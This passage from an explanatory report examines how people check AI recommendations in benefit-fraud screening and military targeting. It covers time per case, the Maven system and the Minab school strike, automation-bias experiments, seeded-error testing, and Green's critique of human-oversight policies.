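| Validity | Expiry and early retest | 12 months, or sooner after a new version, a new data source or three months away |
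| Limits | Cases the person may not check | Disability claims; claims from colleagues or relatives |

Stopping 15 of 20 wrong flags in the practice cases is a catch rate of 75%, but with so few cases the caseworker's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. The record should therefore give the counts and not just "passed". The agency also has to choose a pass mark, because none of the rules described earlier sets one. A mark that is high enough for opening an inquiry may be too low for stopping a payment.

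The qualification record should name whoever signed it, and that person should not be the manager who needs the queue cleared. When the qualification expires, the caseworker should check flags only under observation, or do other work, until the retest. This follows the rule in manual 8140.03 for people who have not yet qualified.

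## Giving checkers enough time: workload and the pace of targeting

A qualified checker with access to all the records still needs time to read them. The civil rules described earlier set no minimum time per case, so each organisation has to work one out. The problem is most serious in targeting, where the US military's software can now process far more targets in a day than it could a few years ago. The number of people who check those targets is not public.

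### How to calculate the time per recommendation

The sum is short:

Minutes per recommendation = checkers × hours × 60 ÷ recommendations

A caseworker with 40 fraud flags and six hours a day for checking has nine minutes for each. If a full check takes 20 minutes, the 40 flags need 800 minutes, which is more than two caseworkers can do in a day. The agency can assign three caseworkers, or it can have one check 18 flags fully and leave the other 22 waiting. If it expects one caseworker to finish all 40 that day, it has in effect decided that most of them will get only a partial check.

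For a military illustration, suppose a headquarters has 20 checkers.

| Recommendations | Checking time | Minutes for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in a day | 20 people on 12-hour shifts | 14.4 |
| 5,000 in a day | 20 people on 12-hour shifts | 2.9 |
| 1,000 in an hour | 20 people for one hour | 1.2 |

The numbers of recommendations come from accounts of a real system, and the team size of 20 comes from an Army exercise. Wartime staffing is not public, so the results are not estimates of how long anyone spent on a target in Iran.

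These figures also overstate the time available, because the calculation leaves out meals and handovers and assumes that only one person looks at each recommendation. If two people have to check it separately, each has half as long.

The average time per recommendation can also make an impossible workload look manageable. Suppose one recommendation in ten is hard and needs an hour. At 1,000 recommendations a day, the 100 hard cases take 6,000 of the team's 14,400 minutes, which leaves about nine minutes for each of the others. At 5,000 a day, the hard cases alone need 30,000 minutes, more than twice the time the team has.

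### Maven and the growth in targets

The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, is the US military's main AI software for finding and selecting targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a single map that combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and other data. Computer-vision models put yellow boxes around possible targets. In the same software, a user can confirm the label, select the target, compare the available aircraft or weapons by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike. Because people give the orders, Maven is a decision-support system, a kind of software that Directive 3000.09 seems not to cover.

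GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) gives figures from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven. Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 a day afterwards. The same staff would then have a fifth as much time for each target.

These figures describe how many targets the software can handle, and the military has usually struck fewer. US forces hit over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to CSIS figures reported by Newsmax. At that pace, a team of 20 would have had 29 to 48 minutes per target. But checkers also have to examine the proposals they reject, and nobody outside the military knows how many there were.

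Manson also describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up on his screen, with little idea why the software had flagged them. One person's experience doesn't show how common this habit is or whether any of the targets were wrong. More time might not have helped him much unless he could also see the evidence behind each flag.

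### Can 20 people do the work of 2,000?

The best-known figure for Maven's efficiency comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. A targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell with more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders hope to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If the cell still has 20 people, each person would have 72 seconds per decision (last row of the table above).

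The comparison is between an exercise and a war. Units in Scarlet Dragon fire live rounds, but at practice targets, where there is no risk that civilians have moved in nearby. The comparison also measures efficiency and includes no error rate for either cell.

Maven's supporters argue that the software removes work that never involved judgement. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who led Project Maven, told an interviewer that staff used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Before Maven, drones collected footage that nobody watched. CSIS cites a satellite company's estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Software that searches this material can find things people would miss, and CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour.

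The exercises offer some support for this. Soldiers told Probasco that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and had worked with its developers to improve it. People who spend all day moving files between systems might not have noticed the decline.

Cukor's percentages allow a rough test of the argument. If 2,000 people spent 3% of their time on analysis, they did the work of 60 full-time analysts. A cell of 20 that did only analysis would have a third as much time for the same number of targets. Cukor was not describing that particular cell, and some of the 2,000 probably had other duties, so the result is only indicative. Still, even software that did all the data gathering would not make up for a cut from 2,000 people to 20. A cell of 100 would have more time to think about each target than the old one, provided commanders did not use the time to process more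 targets.

Figures from Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, suggest that planners had far less time per target in the war on Iran than in the second Gulf War. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* quotes him as saying that planning for about 1,000 targets in the earlier war took 50 to 100 people six months, while in the war on Iran one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Working 12 hours a day, that person would have had about five minutes per target. In the earlier war, even 50 people working 40-hour weeks would have had about 52 hours per target. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and planning is only part of the process, but on his figures that one person had little time for extra deliberation.

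### The checks a target is meant to pass

Several groups of people normally handle a proposed target. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) draws on US doctrine and interviews to list intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (staff who prepare targets), lawyers, operational commanders and launch crews. In recent years, specialists in civilian harm had also routinely reviewed targets, although this was not mandatory. The table shows roughly which questions these people must answer between them.

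| Question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| What is this object or building, and who uses it? | Recent images and reports |
| Where exactly is it? | Coordinates, which go out of date quickly for a vehicle |
| Is it a lawful target? | Its present use, as well as the law |
| Are civilians there or nearby? | Recent knowledge of the area and the time of day |
| Does striking it serve the operation? | The commander's current objectives |
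| Which weapon suits it? | The position and supplies of friendly forces |
| Has anything changed since approval? | A last look before launch |

Software can greatly speed up the choice of weapon, since the military knows where its own aircraft are and how much fuel they have. It can also bring existing intelligence together faster. But if the latest image of a building is from 2015, retrieving it faster doesn't help an analyst learn how the building is used now. Someone has to notice the date and ask for a new image, which may mean waiting for a drone or a satellite to pass over.

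Some checks remain slow even with good software. According to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, the 18th Airborne Corps reported as an achievement that it could complete a procedure called Sensitive Target Approval and Review within two hours in an exercise. A team that averages three minutes per target can't spend two hours on many of them.

### The school in Minab

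On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and US records still classified it as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

Accounts of the death toll differ. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Iran has said that 168 children aged seven to 12 died, according to Newsmax, but Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reports Iranian claims of 168 to 180 deaths in all, including teachers and parents. The US government had not confirmed any figure when Fox published its report in March.

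The fullest account of the cause comes from anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. They described an accumulation of smaller failures:

- **Old intelligence.** Satellite images show that walls and entrances separated the school from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings.
- **A warning in the wrong place.** One analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database.
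- **Haste.** The order for an overwhelming first day shortened the time for finalising targets. Maven reduced much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.
- **Reliance on software.** Some staff at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why.
- **Missing reviewers.** Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site.

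A Palantir spokesperson told the paper that there was no evidence its software was at fault and that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

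These accounts do not establish which failure was decisive. Officials said it was unclear whether a civilian-harm review would have raised doubts about the site. More time might have helped, since a checker who looked at a recent image could have seen the pitch. But the analyst's note was in a separate system, so a targeteer with an extra hour would not have found it without knowing where to look.

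If staff did take the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the intelligence was current, they made an error of omission. A unit can prevent this with little effort by telling checkers in writing what the software does not examine. Palantir has since added a function that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. The function may well be useful, but checkers will need to know its limits too, or they may make the same mistake again.

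The Pentagon has released very little. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command would lead the investigation. Around the same time, ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) claimed that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility, but its source was a New York Times report on preliminary internal findings. In September the Los Angeles Times wrote that the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility, although officials said the full report had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon had not released the report by late November.

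In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found that the United States had not taken every feasible step to confirm the school was a military target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime, according to the Los Angeles Times. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* quotes a White House spokeswoman's response that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

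### What witnesses told Congress about speed

The day before the mission's announcement, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held its hearing on military AI. Military Times reports warnings that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify its results, and that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. At the same hearing, Anna Mysyshyn said that an approval button does not demonstrate control, and Joseph Chapa described how hard it can be to reconstruct a recommendation.

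Their two points are connected, because a checker who has to reconstruct why the software chose a building needs much longer than one who can open the reasons and sources with a click. A commander who can't add staff could still gain time by demanding better records from the supplier. But the testimony was expert opinion and did not measure how long checks take or how many errors get through.

### Somalia before and after Maven

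Maven had been in use for years before the war on Iran, which allows a longer comparison. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. The Intercept published the analysis in November with Airwars, which monitors civilian harm and supplied the counts. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the results, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

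| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths goes with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the larger number of strikes and roughly 19 reflect more deaths per strike.

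The counts can't show that Maven caused either increase. According to The Intercept (2020), President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities in March 2017, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that strikes would not harm civilians. The looser rules therefore applied for about nine months of the earlier period and all of the later one. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

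The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* describes a secret military investigation of a strike in April 2018. The investigators blamed faulty intelligence and hasty, imprecise targeting by a cell whose members considered themselves inexperienced, but concluded that the strike had complied with the rules of engagement. There is no public evidence that AI played a part.

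The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and it may not always know. After a US strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in February 2024, a Central Command official said publicly that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify targets in that night's operation. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), when reporters asked about the strike that killed al-Rawi, a spokesperson first said there was no indication of AI use, then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether that strike was AI-assisted. Without a record of AI use for each strike, the military cannot compare the error rate for targets that AI proposed with the rate for targets that people found.

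Shabibi is right to conclude, more narrowly, that the Somali figures contain no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm, which its advocates claim AI can do. Maven might also have contributed to the deaths by helping the military find more targets, even if each recommendation was as accurate as before. Palantir responded to the analysis by saying that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war.

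### Twenty seconds for each name

In its war in Gaza, Israel used a system called Lavender, which at one stage identified 37,000 people as potential targets because of apparent links to Hamas. An Israeli intelligence source gave the most widely quoted figure for checking time: "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage". The source described handling dozens of targets a day, with no role except as "a stamp of approval".

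The Israeli military disputed such accounts when they appeared in 2024. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be true if some officers did not carry out the required examination. The anonymous source described only their own practice, so the quotation does not establish how long other officers took.

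If the account is accurate, workload alone does not explain the 20 seconds. At that speed, an officer with 60 names a day would finish in 20 minutes, but a 12-hour shift would allow 12 minutes for each name. The officer may have had other duties, been ordered to move quickly, or seen no reason to look further. In that case, more staff would not have changed much unless someone had also required them to open the evidence.

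## Arranging and testing the check

A checker with enough time may still agree too easily, so an organisation has to decide how recommendations reach its checkers and measure which errors they catch. Researchers tested several arrangements in 2025 and 2026, mostly on doctors, students and online volunteers rather than caseworkers or targeteers. The results give an organisation good reason to try an arrangement, but it can't use them to predict what share of errors its own checkers will catch.

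### Judging before seeing the recommendation

People who see an AI system's answer tend to shift their own towards it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts adjusted their estimates towards the AI's whether or not this made them more accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which wrong AI ratings cut very experienced radiologists' accuracy on mammograms from 82% to 46%. Checkers who write down their own view before seeing the recommendation at least have something to compare it with.

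A randomised trial of 70 US doctors gives little support to having people judge a case before they see the AI's advice. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), one group consulted a GPT-4 system from the start of each diagnostic case, while the other wrote down answers first. Doctors who started with the AI scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, but this difference could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did better by about nine percentage points. The AI alone did about as well as either group, so the trial mainly tested how well doctors used good advice and is weaker evidence on whether judging first helps people resist bad advice.

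Research on how to stop people following bad advice is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which withholding information, or making people commit to a judgement first, reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. It also cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such measures failed.

A stronger argument for judging first is that it leaves a record. One group of doctors had written down their initial answers, so Everett and colleagues could see that scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the AI's advice and fell in 12. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends that clinics record the initial decision, the AI result and the final decision. A benefits agency that did the same could count how often caseworkers abandon a right answer. The doctors who judged first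 took about a minute longer per case, although the difference was not statistically significant. For a caseworker with 40 flags, an extra minute per flag would add 40 minutes to the day.

The form should also let the checker write "cannot tell" before the recommendation appears. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI advice reduced how often people withheld judgement by about 16 percentage points and lowered their accuracy by about 18 points. Higher stakes did not significantly change either effect. A caseworker who would have sent a claim back for payslips may decide it immediately after seeing a score.

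### Asking for reasons both ways

Requiring a written reason for agreement as well as disagreement has better direct support. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), GPT-4.1 suggested eight changes to each student's draft research proposal. Four were deliberately flawed, with faults such as invented references or an irrelevant data source. Some of the 129 students in the main comparison had to justify each decision to accept or reject a suggestion.

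| | No reasons required | Reasons required |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |

When students had to give reasons in a text box, the catch rate rose from 35% to 59% with no increase in false rejections. That is a large gain for such a simple requirement, but these students still accepted two in five flawed suggestions, and many of their reasons were superficial. An agency can go further than the researchers did by requiring a source record to be cited for each reason.

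Steps like this can irritate the people who have to follow them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reviews research in which the measures that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. A one-sentence reason is probably tolerable for every flag, but the agency would do better to require a long form only for a few high-stakes decisions.

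### Explanations and confidence levels

An explanation helps when it makes the recommendation easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if verifying the answer took less effort than working it out alone. A caseworker can easily check "March payslip shows A$1,400, claim form shows nothing" if it comes with a link to the payslip. "This claim resembles past overpayments" sounds like a reason but gives the caseworker no document to check.

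Plausible written explanations can make human checking less reliable. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, written reasoning from the AI significantly increased over-reliance, while highlighting in the text had no notable effect. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes a 2021 study of antidepressant choices in which clinicians chose the correct treatment less often when they received wrong recommendations with simple explanations.

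Confidence levels have worked better, and the EDPS checklist includes them. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong, although they still tended to follow some wrong advice. Asking people to reflect on their own confidence made little difference.

A displayed confidence score has to match how often recommendations with that score are right. If a system shows 90% confidence, about nine in ten of those recommendations should be right, and an agency can test this on old cases with known outcomes. In one of Yorke's GPT-4o configurations, almost every output had a score close to 100%, including many that disagreed with human coders. An agency that finds this pattern in its own scores should not display them.

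### Choosing which outputs a person sees

Sending only some outputs to people saves time. The experts who checked AI marking for Faas and colleagues preferred to concentrate on borderline answers and the system's known weaknesses. But the routing rule also limits what checkers can catch:

Overall catch rate = share of wrong recommendations sent to a checker × checker's catch rate

In the main configuration of Yorke's experiment, the review rule sent 36% of outputs to a person. The remaining outputs were more accurate than the full set (83.6% against 69.6%), so the rule picked out weaker ones. Yet these figures imply that about a third of the wrong labels (those that differed from the human coding) were among the outputs nobody would review. Checkers who caught 70% of the errors they saw would stop only about 46% of all errors. In the configuration that sent only 0.9% of outputs for review,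 nobody would have reviewed about 98% of the wrong labels.

Comparing several AI answers and reviewing only those that differ would not solve this. On 191 questions, all eight configurations agreed with each other but not with the human coders. They were versions of one model, so they could easily share a mistake.

An agency can protect itself by also checking a random sample of the outputs that the rule does not select. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of US food-benefit reviews, gives this some support. When the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors instead of 80%, 17 jurisdictions still reached the error target if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did if ordinary case reviews continued alongside the AI. A sample of unflagged claims would also give the benefits agency some idea of the errors of omission.

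### Adding a second checker

Suppose two checkers each catch 70% of wrong recommendations, and either can block one alone. If their misses are unrelated, the second catches 70% of the 30% that the first missed, which adds 21 percentage points and brings the total to 91%. But the errors that one person misses are often the harder ones to spot. If the second checker misses 60% of them, 18% of all errors get through, and the second checker adds 12 points, for a total of 82%.

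Research is mixed on whether a second searcher helps find rare targets, such as tumours or weapons. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which a second searcher helped and another in which it did not. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites evidence that when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too.

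Checkers' errors become correlated for several reasons:

- **The same missing information.** Two supply officers without access to the deployment orders would both approve the gearbox forecast.
- **The same training.** If a course leaves out a type of fault, everyone who took it may overlook that fault.
- **The same recommendation.** A persuasive wrong answer can pull both people in its direction.
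- **Knowledge of the other check.** The second person may defer to the first.

Hiding the first checker's conclusion from the second is the easiest remedy. Giving the second checker different records or a different question should help more, because it also addresses the missing information.

An AI system can act as a second checker, but it needs the same isolation from the first answer. Everett and colleagues instructed their system to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the doctor's answer still influenced its supposedly independent analysis. Withholding the first answer is safer than relying on such an instruction.

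A pair's error rates also depend on whether one or both checkers must object to stop a recommendation. If each checker wrongly stops 5% of sound recommendations and one objection is enough, the pair could stop almost 10%. If both must object, the pair wrongly stops fewer sound recommendations but also catches fewer faulty ones, 49% if their judgements are independent. Under the EU's two-person rule for remote biometric identification, both people must confirm a match, so either can stop it. Breast Screen Victoria in Australia uses a compromise, described by Chen and Howe, in which a third radiologist decides when two disagree.

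### Placing seeded errors safely

Airports already test people with seeded errors. Their software projects a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, and notifies the screener immediately afterwards that the threat was artificial. Becker and colleagues report that screeners whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must attend remedial training. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require such systems, although some of the images look unrealistic.

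No public agency appears to publish a comparable catch rate for people who check AI recommendations. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes setting a standard for "effective" oversight as an unsolved problem. An agency can still run its own test. For the fraud flags, it could work like this:

1. **Start with closed cases whose outcomes are certain.** Remove anything that identifies the claimant, then introduce one fault.
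2. **Vary the faults.** *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tested AI reviewers on financial statements, used figures from the wrong period, figures from another company and transposed digits. The benefits versions would be last year's wages, a namesake's wages and a mistyped amount.
3. **Include sound cases too.** Without them, the test can't measure false rejections.
4. **Block every test case from causing action.** Before the first test, someone should accept a dummy case and confirm that no letter goes out.
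5. **Keep the answers outside the team.** The person who holds them removes the test cases from case files and statistics afterwards.
6. **Tell checkers that tests happen, but not which cases they are.** They should also know how managers will use the results.

The EDPS supports regular tests of this kind, as long as they do not affect individuals or impair operators' work. A military unit should run them in a simulator or an exercise, because someone could be killed if an error planted for the test were not blocked on a live strike list.

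#### How seeding can distort the result

People miss more errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. A practice set in which half the flags are wrong will therefore probably overstate the catch rate in live work. But testing at realistic error rates is slow. If one flag in 50 is a seeded error, a caseworker who handles 40 flags a day needs about three months to see 50 seeded errors. A team of ten would need just over six days, but their combined result could hide one very weak checker.

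Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among similar shapes. Extra trials with a target, followed by feedback, helped them find the other rare targets. A later experiment with two kinds of target found that the benefit depended on how often each kind appeared in the extra trials. By analogy, caseworkers who often see seeded namesake errors may get better at finding those but not outdated wages, so the agency should rotate the kinds of fault it seeds and report results for each kind.

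*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, and feedback after every trial strengthened this tendency. Repeatedly hearing that nothing was wrong probably teaches people not to expect errors, so it is better to tell caseworkers about the seeded errors they missed than to confirm every routine acceptance.

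The test should count what checkers stop, because people can notice an error and do nothing about it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of planted errors and 10% of correct outputs. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases with planted errors and 17% of cases where the AI was right.

### Interpreting catches and false rejections

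Suppose caseworker A stops 35 of 50 seeded errors, a catch rate of 70% (95% confidence interval about 56% to 81%). The caseworker also stops 10 of 200 sound cases, a false rejection rate of 5% (95% confidence interval about 3% to 9%).

If 2% of 10,000 live recommendations are wrong, then at these rates A stops 140 of the 200 errors and lets 60 through. It also stops 490 of the 9,800 sound recommendations. Because the test was small, the interval for the catch rate is wide, consistent with anything from 38 to 88 missed errors.

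A's overall accuracy would be 94.5%. A caseworker who accepted every recommendation would be right 98% of the time but catch none of the errors.

Signal detection theory offers a better summary. It separates sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong recommendations from sound ones, from the criterion, the amount of evidence a person needs before stopping one:

Sensitivity (d′) = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

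Criterion (c) = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 5% becomes −1.64. A higher d′ means the checker is better at telling bad recommendations from good ones. A lower c means the checker stops recommendations on weaker evidence. The table compares A with two other invented caseworkers.

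| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 70% | 88% | 88% |
| False rejection rate | 5% | 16% | 5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.17 | 2.17 | 2.82 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.56 | −0.09 | 0.23 |
| Errors let through, of 200 | 60 | 24 | 24 |
| Sound recommendations stopped, of 9,800 | 490 | 1,568 | 490 |

B is no better than A at recognising errors but catches more of them by stopping recommendations more readily. Telling A to be more careful may produce B's results, whereas C's probably require better records, training or more time. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that two systems can produce equal accuracy while shifting users' evidence thresholds differently, so an agency should compare both rates when it changes a screen.

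Seeding may itself make readers more willing to report a target. Chen and Howe compared two readers per image with a single reader who also saw many seeded targets, with the total workload held equal. With simulated tumours, the seeded arrangement produced more catches and more false alarms, while readers' ability to tell tumours from non-tumours stayed about the same.

Whether B is better depends on the decision. Compared with A, B prevents 36 more wrong actions but stops 1,078 more sound ones, or about 30 for each extra wrong action prevented. That may be worthwhile if the action is to suspend someone's benefit and a stop delays it by a day. It is harder to justify when a wrong flag only opens an inquiry.

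### Why the override rate is not enough

The override rate is the share of recommendations that checkers stop or change. It is easy to collect, because nobody needs to know which recommendations were wrong, but this is also its main weakness. In each of these invented cases, checkers stop 2% of 10,000 recommendations:

| | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones stopped | Sound ones stopped | Errors let through |
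|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI, good checker | 200 | 180 | 20 | 20 |
| Poor AI, weak checker | 1,000 | 150 | 50 | 850 |
| Good AI, checker who stops cases at random | 200 | 4 | 196 | 196 |

A low override rate doesn't show that the AI is good or that the checking is bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) uses four measures: following right advice, overriding wrong advice, following wrong advice and overriding right advice. An agency can calculate all four only from cases with known answers.

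The override rate is still useful for deciding when to investigate. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the British regulator's advice to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have assessed its outputs. A reviewer who agrees 99% of the time and can point to the payslips may be doing the job well. A sudden drop in the override rate from 6% to 2% also deserves attention, especially if neither the software nor the mix of claims has changed. But managers should not set a target for overrides, because caseworkers could meet it by rejecting sound flags.

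### When to retrain, slow down or suspend

The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, calls for documented error tolerances and suggests returning to manual review when results fall outside them. It leaves the organisation to set the tolerances. The agency can start by deciding how many wrong actions it is prepared to accept.

Suppose it will tolerate at most 80 unnecessary inquiries per 10,000 flags. If 200 flags are wrong, checkers must stop at least 120, which makes the minimum catch rate 60%. With 50 seeded errors, the agency could use these thresholds:

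| Seeded errors caught | Compared with the 60% minimum | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 37 or more | The whole 95% interval is above it | Continue and retest on schedule |
| 24 to 36 | The interval includes it | Retrain or slow down, then test with 50 more |
| 23 or fewer | The whole interval is below it | Suspend use for this decision until a retest succeeds |

Caseworker A's 35 falls in the middle band, so it is not yet good enough, even though the catch rate looks comfortably above the minimum. The agency also needs to cap false rejections, perhaps at 10%, or checkers could pass by rejecting more recommendations, whether right or wrong.

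Caseworkers who mostly miss one type of fault need retraining on it. If they miss errors late in the shift or in files they never opened, they need fewer cases. *Counting the Bandages* shows the effect of leaving records unopened with an AI reviewer, which caught 32% of seeded errors when it could look up one figure, 48% with three look-ups and all of them with nine. People may improve at a different rate, but they also can't find errors in records they don't open.

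The EDPS also recommends testing operators periodically without the system's help. If a caseworker judges the same kinds of cases well alone but misses errors when shown a score, the problem is probably the recommendation or the way the screen presents it, which more training in benefit law would not fix.

Some findings should lead the agency to stop using the AI immediately, without waiting for 50 seeded errors. For example, a test case that a checker rejected might still have triggered a letter, or the AI's error rate might rise sharply. The agency can estimate that rate by fully reviewing a random sample of live recommendations. If it doubles to 4%, checkers who catch 60% of errors would miss 160, and they would have to catch 80% to stay within the tolerance.

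To suspend an AI system, an agency needs a manual procedure that staff can start the same day, and enough people to run it. The ICO suggests agreeing in advance how long the substitute arrangement will last while developers fix the fault. Under the EDPS checklist, operators can halt the whole system without risk of reprisal if they suspect a systemic problem. If an agency gives this power only to the manager responsible for the backlog, that manager may not use it.

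## Deciding how far to rely on a human checker

Once an agency has measured its checkers' catch rate, it must still decide how much protection to expect from them. Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that governments expect far too much.

### Green's argument

Green reviewed 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress the discretion of the official using the system, and 7 call for meaningful human input. Green thinks all three approaches fail. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign them off. Officials with discretion often use it badly, as when US judges override recommendations to release defendants. Meaningful input requires people to understand the system without relying on it too much, but explanations can make them trust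 wrong advice, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Agencies also often buy software that predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find the software's mistakes.

Green's second objection is that a promise of human oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider at sentencing a score of reoffending risk, COMPAS, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But if the score never changes a sentence, courts have no reason to use it, and if it does, the Supreme Court's worries about errors and bias still apply.

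The same promise shifts blame to people lower down. Detroit police arrested a Black man after face-recognition software wrongly matched him. The software companies blamed the investigators, and the police chief called it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

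In the first of the two stages of Green's alternative, the agency justifies the system in writing. Green would rule out some uses entirely, including police face recognition. For the rest, the agency asks how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the system is, given the stakes. If the decision needs little judgement and the system is trustworthy, the agency can rely mostly on the software. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the system is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people also decide alone unless trials show that the system improves their decisions. The agency runs those trials with volunteers and then with its own staff, and keeps monitoring afterwards.

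In the second stage, the public or an elected body must approve the justification before the agency may use the system. Green models this stage on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

This process is weak because the agency writes its own justification. In the experiment with parliamentary questions, Yorke raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% by dropping the questions on which the model's configurations disagreed, without changing any answers. A council that saw only the higher figure could approve a system it would otherwise have refused. A military targeting tool raises a different problem because its test results are probably classified. An independent reviewer with security clearance could replace the public vote, though with less democratic authority.

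### How well the premises hold up

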